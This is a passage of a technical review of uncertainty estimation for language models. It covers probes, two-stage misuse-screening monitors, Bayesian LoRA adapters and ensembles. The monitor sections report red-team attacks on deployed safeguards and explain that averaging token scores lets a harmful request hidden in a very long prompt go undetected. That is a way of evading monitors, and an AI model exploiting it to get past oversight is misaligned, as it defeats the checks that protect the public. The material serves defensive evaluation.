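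Zabolotnyi and colleagues also tested this distance as a predictor of errors. On their two 7-billion-parameter models, it was close to chance (AUROC 0.51 to 0.61) and the highest class probability did better (0.60 to 0.88). On two much smaller models, the distance did far better than it had on the large ones, and it beat the highest class probability in three of ten tests.

These results don't show that the distance fails to detect unfamiliar inputs, its original purpose, because every test input came from a familiar dataset. An unfamiliar input also isn't necessarily one the model will get wrong. A pharmacy service's model may correctly answer a question about dosing a horse, even if nothing similar was in its training data, yet wrongly answer an ambiguous question about aspirin that is close to that data. The distance is therefore better used to send unfamiliar inputs for review than to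 replace the confidence score.

### Screening requests for misuse

Companies now also use probes to look for harmful requests in live services. False alarms outnumber correct detections in this task because nearly all users are harmless. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a detector that catches 95% of them and flags 1% of the rest raises about 10,000 false alarms while catching 95 harmful conversations.

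Alfano and colleagues built their probe to detect help with cyberattacks in long sessions between users and AI agents. It reduces the activations of one layer of Beam to 64 numbers per token and passes them through a small recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of the earlier tokens. The probe has about 350,000 parameters. A language model divided the training conversations into over a million passages and labelled each passage as harmful or harmless. The team set the probe's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set, and did the same for Kimi K3, a large language model prompted with the misuse policy.

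| Result on the test conversations | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe is much better than Kimi K3 at finding the harmful passage, although part of its lead comes from flagging more passages overall. The two are nearly equal at deciding whether a conversation contains any harm. The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on labels made by the same procedure as the test labels, while Kimi K3 was only prompted.

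Most of the probe's false alarms on passages came from harmful conversations. It flagged 21.0% of the passages labelled harmless in those conversations, compared with 0.80% in wholly harmless ones. The team inspected the flagged passages from harmful conversations and found that many appeared to contain harmful content that the labelling had missed.

On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 scored whole sessions in this test. The team also replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's safeguards. With the probe, the share of all attack attempts that succeeded without being caught fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had no feedback from the probe, so this doesn't test how well it would resist deliberate evasion.

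### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

A two-stage system runs the probe on every request and calls a slower, more accurate classifier only when needed. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Their system accepts requests below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model.

They tested this on requests for help with cyberattacks, using probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their measure of error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Their chosen probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The ranking reversed when the team cut the weight on missed attacks to a fifth of its earlier value and reset the thresholds, with errors of 0.88% for the probe and 1.32% for Flash.

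Sending the doubtful cases to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone. The paper gives their share as 8% in its main results and about 3% in an appendix. The reported cost, roughly one fiftieth of Flash's, fits the smaller share better. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. Google has since drawn on these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

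Cunningham and colleagues tested a two-stage system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The system was designed to stop requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitored every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score for escalated exchanges was a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

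The two-stage system used about 40 times less compute than running a single large classifier on everything. Escalating only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage would account for a factor of about 18. Most of the rest came from a newer second-stage classifier that used about three times less compute.

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision also helps. On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe alone did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier, and averaging their scores did better than either. The two scores were less correlated than those of two separate language-model classifiers, so each caught some attacks that the other missed. The team chose the best weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the measured result, but equal weights did almost as well.

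Paid testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the complete system. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and no single attack drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. The new rate is lower, but even at the old rate, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding no more than one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. The test therefore shows that the new system, which uses far less compute, is probably not much weaker than the old one, but it does not show that the new system is stronger.

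### Long inputs

Probes trained on short texts can fail completely on long ones because of how they combine token scores. Suppose a probe averages the scores, and a harmful request has 200 tokens that each score 4. On its own, the request averages 4. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens where all the others score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

Using the highest token score instead solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 59% for one of 900,000 tokens.

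Kramár and colleagues found both kinds of failure when they tested probes on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The attention probe in the table learns how much weight to give each token in the average.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
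| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest token scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

A larger version of the probe that used the highest token scores flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The team's chosen design avoids that overhead. It computes a weighted average over every ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest, so a single odd token matters less and a short request isn't averaged out over a long prompt.

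Alfano and colleagues also trained their recurrent network on long conversations, but its detection still got worse as the amount of preceding text grew, as did the language models' detection. The cause is hard to isolate because long sessions may differ from short ones in content as well as length. Long sessions also give any detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

### New domains and misleading labels

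Probes are trained on whatever examples a team has, which are often synthetic. When Alfano and colleagues trained their probe only on conversations from their automated attack generator, it scored 0.937 on new conversations from the same generator but 0.698 on real and purchased ones. The score is an AUROC restricted to false-alarm rates below 10% and rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. Training on a mixed set of about the same size raised the score on real and purchased conversations to 0.836 and lowered the score on generated ones by only 0.007.

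The probe also lost its lead on isolated requests, as opposed to long sessions. It caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. At low false-alarm rates, all three language models in the comparison separated harmful from harmless requests better than the probe did.

A few labelled examples from a new domain can improve a probe a lot. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which someone had a lot at stake. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would run raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples it exceeded 0.97, better than a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A team also has to retrain a probe whenever the underlying model changes, because its weights fit only that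 model's activations.

More training data won't help if a probe can predict the labels with a shortcut. A truth probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" may learn to detect whether two names belong together, which gives the wrong answer for "Paris is not in France". *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites such failures on negated statements as a reason to judge probes mainly on unfamiliar data.

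Probes trained on labels for whole conversations may learn a similar shortcut. In matched tests by Alfano and colleagues, one such probe scored 0.958 at recognising harmful conversations, slightly above the 0.947 of a probe trained on labelled passages. But it scored only 0.641 at finding the harmful requests inside them, while the other probe scored 0.900. The first probe had probably learned what harmful conversations look like in general. That could be good enough for a team that only wants to refer conversations for review, but not for blocking a particular reply.

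Comparing a probe with simple baselines can reveal some shortcuts before deployment. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a probe to predict a model's success from its activations, then trains two baseline classifiers on the same labels, one using only the number of words in the prompt and the other only word frequencies. If either baseline does as well as the probe, the activations are unnecessary, and the labels may reflect little more than the length or topic of the question.

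## Approximate Bayesian inference over a small part of the network

Bayesian methods derive uncertainty from the data that trained the model, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of whatever it detects. The training data never determine the weights completely, because many slightly different settings would fit them about equally well. If all these settings give the same answer to a new question, the training data support that answer, but if they disagree, the model's answer partly reflects chance in the training run.

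### Averaging over plausible weights

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights θ before any training, and updates it with the training data D. The result is the posterior, p(θ | D), which gives high probability to weights that fit the data well. The prediction for an input x is an average over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The usual way to estimate this integral is to draw perhaps ten sets of weights, run the input through the model with each, and average the resulting probabilities. Most methods in this section, unlike deep ensembles, fit one distribution around a single trained solution.

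The posterior over all the weights of a large model is infeasible to compute. Even a Gaussian approximation needs a covariance matrix with 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Researchers therefore treat most of the network as fixed and apply Bayesian inference only to the last layer or a LoRA adapter.

There is also a statistical reason to concentrate on the adapter. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) argues that Bayesian methods have no clear advantage in pretraining, partly because the datasets are so large. Fine-tuning may use only a few hundred examples, which leave much more uncertainty about the right weights.

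### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights θ*. The derivation has four steps:

1. Training looks for the weights with the highest log posterior. The slope is zero at that point, so a second-order expansion leaves only a constant and a curvature term: log p(θ | D) ≈ constant − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*). The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the negative log posterior.
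2. Exponentiating both sides gives a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance Σ = H⁻¹. Where the curvature is steep, a small change in the weights fits the data much worse, so the plausible weights lie close to θ*.
3. With a Gaussian prior, H = F + λI. The Fisher information F approximates the curvature that comes from the data, and λ is the strength of the prior.
4. Near θ*, the logits are roughly linear in the weights: f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ*) + J(θ − θ*). The matrix J contains the change in each logit per unit change in each weight. The logits therefore also have a Gaussian distribution, with mean f(x; θ*) and covariance J Σ Jᵀ.

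The diagonal of J Σ Jᵀ gives a variance for each logit. If only the last layer is uncertain, step 4 is exact, because the logits are a linear function of that layer's weights.

Suppose a model has one uncertain weight with a curvature of 1, so the weight's variance is also 1. If an input's logit changes by 2 for each unit change in the weight, the logit's variance is 2² × 1 = 4. For an input whose logit changes by 5, the variance is 25. If extra training data raises the curvature to 100, the two logit variances drop to 0.04 and 0.25.

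### From a variance to a confidence

With two options, the probability of the first depends only on the difference between the two logits. Suppose this difference has a mean of 2. Without any variance, the confidence is sigmoid(2) = 0.88. With a variance s², the average probability is approximately

sigmoid(2 / √(1 + πs²/8))

This gives about 0.78 at a variance of 4 and 0.65 at a variance of 25. The confidence drops because some plausible weights give the other option a higher probability. These weights make up about 16% of draws at a variance of 4 and 34% at 25.

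The square root works like a temperature, here 1.60 and 3.29, but each input gets its own. Two questions with the same mean logit can therefore get different confidence, which ordinary temperature scaling can't do. In principle, Bayesian averaging can thus improve ranking as well as calibration. At the lower variance of 0.25, the confidence is 0.87, almost the same as with no variance, so the correction fades as more training data reduce the variance.

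### A last layer that responds to distance

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its predictions are confident near the training points and uncertain far from them. An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets, so the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) uses an approximation as the network's last layer.

The layer passes the final activation h through fixed random weights and a cosine, φ = cos(Wh + b), and computes the logits from φ. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) gives the variance of each logit as

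φᵀ (ΨᵀΨ + I)⁻¹ φ

where each row of Ψ is the φ of one training example. Consider an input whose φ has length 1 and points in a single direction. If the squares of the training examples' values in that direction add up to 99, the variance is 1/100. If no training example has any component in that direction, the variance is 1. All options share the same variance, so the correction lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs without changing the answer.

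This only works if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar activations. An ordinary network can map a strange image to the same activation as a familiar one. SNGP therefore uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each hidden layer can stretch its input and helps distant inputs stay distant. On two toy problems in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), SNGP was the only network-based method whose uncertainty resembled that of a full Gaussian process.

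Gillis and Trappenberg report that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, with little more computation than one forward pass. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) describes SNGP as a minimal change to the training pipeline, but the change affects every hidden layer during training. A team with a frozen model can therefore replace the last layer but can't make the earlier layers preserve distance.

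### Laplace-LoRA

Laplace-LoRA applies the Laplace approximation to an already trained adapter. The full covariance would still be too large, at about 20 trillion numbers for an adapter with 4.5 million weights. The method therefore treats the adapter's matrices as independent and approximates the curvature of each as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices. One describes the inputs to the adapter matrix, and the other describes the gradients at its outputs. For an 8 by 4,096 adapter matrix, this reduces about a billion numbers to 17 million, which can be compressed further.

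The adapter doesn't need training. Jiang and Park (2026), in *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, centre the Gaussian on an adapter whose matrices multiply to zero, so the average weights are those of the released model. They apply this to diffusion language models, which can fill in masked tokens in any order, and use predictions averaged over sampled weights to decide which tokens to fill in first. Calibration error fell on coding, mathematics, planning and molecule generation, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. However, every decoding step needs an extra pass through the model for each sampled set of weights.

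### Adding noise to a finished adapter

Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) avoids computing curvature. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, add random noise to a trained adapter and look for the largest amount that leaves performance almost unchanged:

1. Rewrite the adapter's product BA so that the columns of B are perpendicular. Their lengths are the singular values dᵢ.
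2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/dᵢ to row i of A. Multiplying by B then scales the noise back to σ, so it is equally large in every direction that the adapter can reach.
3. Use binary search to find the largest σ that changes the NLL on a set of "anchor" examples by no more than 0.3%.
4. For each new input, draw ten noisy adapters and average their predictions.

With singular values of 4 and 0.5 and σ = 0.02, for example, the two rows of A get noise of 0.005 and 0.04.

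The anchor examples can be the original training data, so the method needs no new labels. If no labels are available, the adapter's own predictions can be used in their place. Shi and colleagues prove that the search is equivalent to a form of Bayesian inference under certain conditions, one of which is that the loss curves upwards as noise increases.

The tolerance is a weak point. If an adapter has memorised its training data and its NLL on that data is 0.01, a 0.3% tolerance allows a change of only 0.00003. The search may then allow very little noise for an adapter that is badly overconfident. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that overfitted adapters can take a larger tolerance, but the user has to choose it.

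### Learning the uncertainty during training

A team that has not yet trained its adapter can learn the weights and their uncertainty together. *BLoB* (2024), short for Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation, learns a mean and a variance for every entry of A. Each training step draws random values for A and minimises

−log p(data | sampled weights) + β · KL(learned distribution ‖ prior)

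The first term penalises noise that makes the predictions worse. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distributions that differ from the prior and so stops the variances from shrinking to zero.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and an adapter of rank 8, BLoB learns 32,768 variances. ScalaBL reduces this to eight by putting a short random vector between the two adapter matrices. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also uses only eight numbers, which are the learned probabilities that each of the adapter's eight components is switched on. It then averages predictions over ten random on-off patterns.

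*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) generates both adapter matrices from small random matrices, 9 by 9 in its main tests. A normalizing flow, which is a learned invertible function, lets the distribution of these small matrices be non-Gaussian. The method adds about 0.42 million parameters to an adapter of 4.48 million and takes 1.2 times as long to train. When a team doesn't need a confidence score, it can merge the average adapter into the model's weights and run the model at normal speed.

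The paper's headline result is that Bayesian-LoRA reduces ECE by 84% compared with plain LoRA on WinoGrande-S, a small set of questions about which of two names fits a blank. The table gives the ECE of adapters for Llama-2-7B on this and other question sets. The adapters in the last three columns were trained on OpenBookQA and tested on subjects from the MMLU exam.

| Method | WinoGrande-S | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Law | Engineering | Health |
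|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 30.8% | 26.1% | 9.8% | 35.2% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 12.8% | 4.6% | 7.2% | 22.7% | 16.1% | 17.4% |
| Laplace, last layer only | 11.6% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 33.6% | 39.7% | 33.5% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.8% | 7.5% | 3.5% | 23.9% | 12.8% | 17.6% |
| BLoB | 9.4% | 9.6% | 3.8% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 16.4% |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 4.9% | 9.2% | 5.7% | 16.5% | 20.4% | 12.9% |

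Temperature scaling accounts for most of the improvement on WinoGrande-S and beats Bayesian-LoRA on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Even on WinoGrande-S, Bayesian-LoRA's NLL was 0.79, worse than temperature scaling (0.68) and BLoB (0.63). Bayesian-LoRA's advantage is clearer on unfamiliar subjects, where it had the lowest ECE in law, health and computer science, but not in engineering. Applying the Laplace approximation only to the last layer worked on familiar questions but hardly helped on the unfamiliar subjects.

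The method also lowered Qwen2.5-14B's ECE on worked solutions to mathematics problems from 12.2% to 5.8%. Temperature scaling lowered it to 10.7% and Laplace-LoRA to 7.1%.

### Uncertainty from a single pass

Most of these methods run the model several times. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) proposes Gaussian-process activations (GAPA), which need only one pass and do not change the model's weights.

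A network applies a fixed function, such as tanh, to the values inside its hidden layers. GAPA replaces this function with a Gaussian process whose mean is that function, so the model's predictions don't change. The variance of the process is small near values stored from the training data and grows with distance from them. To keep this fast, GAPA compresses the stored values and uses only the 50 nearest to each new input.

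The variance then passes through the remaining layers. In a linear layer, each output's variance is the sum of the input variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. Each later activation function multiplies the variance by the square of its slope. The result is a variance for each logit, as in the Laplace approximation.

How to interpret the variance is debatable. Tanh is a known function, so the variance does not represent doubt about its values. In effect, the variance measures distance from the training data, as the Mahalanobis distance does, and shares its weakness as a predictor of errors.

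GAPA detects unfamiliar inputs well. With a ResNet-56 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it separated familiar images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.924 for the unmodified classifier. Testing took 3.3 seconds with GAPA and 0.9 seconds without it. The best competitor reached an AUROC of 0.960 but took 364 seconds. GAPA's NLL on familiar images was 0.230, worse than the 0.185 to 0.213 of most Laplace variants.

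Bergna and colleagues also added GAPA to Llama-3.2-3B and tested whether its uncertainty could distinguish Wikipedia text, the source of the stored activations, from general web text. With more than about 1,000 stored points, GAPA did better than even the best single temperature, which the team chose using the test labels. A last-layer Laplace approximation did no better than chance. GAPA's main drawback is its memory use. Storing 100,000 vectors of 3,072 numbers, for example, takes about 0.6 gigabytes per layer at two bytes per number.

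In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), Grünefeld and colleagues assume that all weights are independent and have the same variance c. The Laplace formula J Σ Jᵀ then simplifies to c times the squared length of the gradient. An output therefore counts as uncertain if small changes to the weights would change it a lot. The method takes one backward pass (the computation that gives gradients during training) on an answer the model has already written. It requires access to the weights, but the model doesn't have to generate extra answers.

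The full score combines this epistemic part with an aleatoric one. The table gives average AUROCs for four models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4.

| Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (epistemic part) | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it alternatives | 0.55 | 0.69 |

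The combined score is the best of these on TruthfulQA but is still weak. On TriviaQA, the model's judgement of its own answer does better. The gradient norm alone is close to guessing on both datasets. Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the trivia tests by Phillips and colleagues with the same Llama model, so this comparison may understate what sampling can achieve.

### A common benchmark

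Most papers on Bayesian adapters use the same few multiple-choice datasets. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, show why these datasets are a weak test of such methods. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. The adapter had almost nothing to learn, so the Bayesian method was mostly a compute-heavy way to correct the model's confidence. The benchmark adds tasks where fine-tuning helps much more, such as matching a plotted curve to its equation, where accuracy rose from 67.3% to 96.6%.

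The team compared the methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and on versions that also accept images. The table shows the ECE for Qwen3-8B, including with the smallest and largest WinoGrande training sets in the study.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande, 160 training examples | WinoGrande, 10,234 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 7.9% | 26.4% | 5.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.8% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
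| Laplace-LoRA | 42.9% | 17.7% | 2.3% |
| TFB | 6.5% | 23.1% | 4.1% |
| BLoB | 3.0% | 12.6% | 3.5% |
| ScalaBL | 3.6% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

Temperature scaling matches the best Bayesian methods on ARC-Challenge. On WinoGrande, the methods differ widely with 160 training examples and much less with 10,234. Their NLL also converges, ranging from 0.64 to 3.03 with the small training set and from 0.34 to 0.39 with the large one, as the Laplace formula would suggest.

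The WinoGrande comparison with temperature scaling is hard to interpret. The team fitted the temperature on 30,164 labelled validation questions, even when it trained the adapter on only 160. In practice, a team with that many labels would use most of them for training. A temperature fitted on so many questions should leave little calibration error if they resemble the test questions, but with the largest training set it slightly raised the error. The validation questions therefore probably differ from the test questions, which would put temperature scaling at a disadvantage.

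Laplace-LoRA failed severely on ARC-Challenge, with an ECE of 42.9%. On the easier ARC questions, its ECE rose from 5.0% for the smallest model to 40.8% for the largest. The largest model was right 97.2% of the time, so its average confidence must have been only about 60%. A likely cause is that the loss has almost no curvature when a model is very confident. In a two-option model, each training example contributes to the curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but 0.01 at 0.99. The prior then determines most of the variance, and Samplawski and colleagues copied the prior's settings from the original code. In the Llama-2 results that Lin and colleagues report, Laplace-LoRA had an ECE of 3.4% on the same dataset, so the method depends heavily on its settings.

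BLoB failed on Qwen3-0.6B with 640 WinoGrande examples despite its low ECE. Its ECE was 1.6%, compared with 40.1% for plain LoRA, but its accuracy was only 50.1%, about what guessing would give on a question with two options. Plain LoRA reached 57.4%. The penalty for departing from the prior had apparently stopped BLoB's adapter from learning.

The benchmark reports accuracy, ECE, NLL and the Brier score, but not AUROC, so it doesn't directly test whether a separate variance for each input improves ranking, the main theoretical advantage over a single temperature.

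### Where Bayesian training improved accuracy

The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. Plain fine-tuning on 1,465 examples barely improved accuracy and made the model far more overconfident. ScalaBL and BLoB were both more accurate than plain LoRA at all three model sizes. ScalaBL scored 42.3% against LoRA's 38.3% for the smallest model and 58.4% against 51.3% for the largest. Temperature scaling can't improve accuracy because it leaves the model's answers unchanged.

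The test set has only 315 problems, so each figure is uncertain by about 3 percentage points. On the curve-matching task, which has 10,000 training examples, ScalaBL was less accurate than plain LoRA at every model size. The largest model scored 94.8% with ScalaBL and 96.6% with plain LoRA. ScalaBL's restrictions seem to help when training data are scarce and hard to learn from, but to reduce accuracy when data are plentiful.

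### Unfamiliar and noisy inputs

Bayesian adapters were also much less overconfident than plain LoRA on unfamiliar questions. When Samplawski and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on OpenBookQA and tested it on five MMLU subjects, the average ECE was 30.6% for plain LoRA, 13.7% for BLoB and 14.8% for ScalaBL. Temperature scaling did about as well, at 14.2%. Lin and colleagues found a larger advantage for their own method, which this comparison did not include.

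In a medical test, the team added increasing noise to radiology images and asked yes-or-no questions about them. Accuracy dropped sharply for every method. At the highest noise level, plain LoRA still gave confident wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA were much less confident when they were wrong. Temperature scaling again did about as well as those four methods.

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that teams who mainly want a calibrated classifier would probably find it simpler to collect validation data and fit a temperature.

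### Response time and memory

The sampling methods in the benchmark ran the whole network ten times per answer, and none was much faster than the others. Their peak memory stayed close to that of plain LoRA because the passes ran one after another. Laplace-LoRA does not rerun the network for each sample, but it was still slower than plain LoRA, and its memory use grew steeply with model size. Training typically took 5 to 20 minutes per run for all methods.

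Using fewer samples reduces the delay. Lin and colleagues found that with two samples, Bayesian-LoRA took 1.5 times as long to respond as plain LoRA, and with four samples it took 2.8 times as long. In the same comparison, BLoB with four samples took 6.3 times as long as plain LoRA, and Laplace-LoRA took 4.4 times as long.

### Choosing which examples to label

Samplawski and colleagues found the strongest case for Bayesian adapters in active learning, where the model helps choose which examples people label next. Their experiment on the curve-matching task started with 10 labelled examples. In each round, they trained a new adapter, scored 1,000 unlabelled examples and added labels for the 10 highest-scoring ones.

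For the Bayesian methods, the score was the disagreement among sampled adapters:

score = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Suppose there are two options, and two sampled adapters give the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each adapter's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the score is the difference, 0.368. If both adapters give 0.5, the score is zero. The average prediction is the same in both cases, but the adapters disagree only in the first, which suggests that the model would learn something from a label there. A single model that gives a probability of 0.5 can't distinguish the two cases, with or without temperature scaling.

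In this experiment, all the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than the single-model methods. ScalaBL, which members of the same team had developed, did especially well. TFB and an ensemble of separately trained adapters also did well.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing better examples, because each method also trained the model that the team tested, and Bayesian training helps on its own when labels are scarce. To separate the two effects, the team could have trained the same kind of adapter on the examples each method chose.

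## Ensembles that share most of their weights

Most of the Bayesian methods above sample weights from around a single trained solution, so their samples tend to make similar mistakes. The members of a deep ensemble are more varied because each one trains separately, but this requires training, storing and running every copy. Weight-sharing ensembles keep one copy of most of the weights and give each member only a small set of its own. This saves memory, but not necessarily computation, because the input may still have to pass through the large model once per member. Sharing also makes the members more alike, which can remove the benefit of having several.

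### Why averaging helps

Averaging helps only to the extent that the members make different errors. Suppose each of M members has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / M)

Averaging four members removes 60% of the variance when the correlation is 0.2, but only 7.5% when it is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, even an unlimited number of members could remove only 10%.

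The same is true of the NLL, which averaging lowers more when the members disagree more. Suppose one member gives an option a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, so the average is 0.7. If the option is right, the members' average loss is 0.40 and the ensemble's is 0.36. If it is wrong, the members' average loss is 1.50 and the ensemble's is 1.20. Fredsgaard and Schmidt explain that the ensemble always does at least as well as its average member, though it can do worse than its best one.

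The members' differences also say something about the source of the uncertainty. The entropy of the average prediction splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + disagreement

The average entropy of the members' predictions estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The disagreement, which is the score used in the active-learning experiment, estimates epistemic uncertainty. In the example, the average prediction of 0.7 has an entropy of 0.611 nats. The members' entropies are 0.325 and 0.693, which average 0.509. The disagreement is the difference between 0.611 and 0.509, or 0.102 nats.

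For numerical predictions, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) uses variances instead. The total variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. In either form, disagreement does not reveal the mistakes that members have in common, and sharing weights makes such mistakes more likely.

### Dropout sampling

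Dropout sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at each training step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Dropout sampling, also called Monte Carlo dropout, leaves it on, runs the same input several times with different random masks and averages the predictions. It adds no parameters, and a model already trained with dropout needs no further training, but each sample requires a separate forward pass.

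Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, apply the idea inside attention, the step in which each token gathers information from the others in proportion to a score for each pair. The method runs a text classifier ten times with dropout on. As it goes, it tracks how much each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the input, varies between passes. In the default version, it then multiplies all of token i's attention scores by

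exp(−λUᵢ)

where Uᵢ is the average standard deviation of the embedding's numbers and λ sets the strength. An unstable token therefore spreads its attention more evenly, much as a higher temperature spreads probability over more options.

Uᵢ is unlikely to measure what the model doesn't know. When dropout zeroes 10% of the numbers in a fixed embedding and scales up the rest to compensate, the standard deviation of each number is a third of its absolute value. Uᵢ therefore mostly reflects how large those numbers are.

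The results were also weak. On three text datasets, UAT-LITE lowered the average ECE of BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, from 10.7% to 9.6%. The abstract reports an average relative reduction of about 20%, but these averages imply about 10%. Ordinary dropout sampling with ten passes and a deep ensemble of five both reached 8.9%. Temperature scaling reached 3.7% alone and 3.8% when added to UAT-LITE. Ten passes took 22.7 times as long as one, so Hossain and colleagues suggest the method for offline work or for cases already flagged as risky. They also report better selective prediction at fixed confidence thresholds, but each method answers a different share of the questions at a given threshold, so part of the improvement may come from answering fewer of them.

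### BatchEnsemble

BatchEnsemble gives each member m its own version of a shared weight matrix W:

Wₘ = W ∘ (rₘ sₘᵀ)

Here rₘ and sₘ are learned vectors, and the circle means multiplying entry by entry. If a weight's row has a factor of 1.1 and its column a factor of 0.9, the member uses 0.99 times the shared weight. These vectors take up very little memory, as we saw from the earlier parameter count.

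The network can compute a member's output without building that member's matrix, because Wₘx = rₘ ∘ (W(sₘ ∘ x)). It scales the input by sₘ, multiplies it by the shared matrix W and scales the result by rₘ. A graphics card can process all four members in one batch, but that batch contains four copies of every input, so the arithmetic still quadruples. A card with spare capacity may return the answer almost as quickly, but on a busy service the extra copies take the place of other users' requests.

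*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* compares the method with its alternatives on small photographs from CIFAR-10 and on heavily corrupted versions of them. Disagreement here is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which in its usual form equals the disagreement term above.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Disagreement | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | Disagreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
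| Single model | 94.1% | 3.4% | – | 55.8% | 32.3% | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 3.2% | 0.002 | 54.7% | 30.8% | 0.008 |
| Dropout sampling | 93.6% | 2.1% | 0.022 | 57.8% | 25.1% | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.7% | 0.037 | 57.5% | 20.6% | 0.176 |

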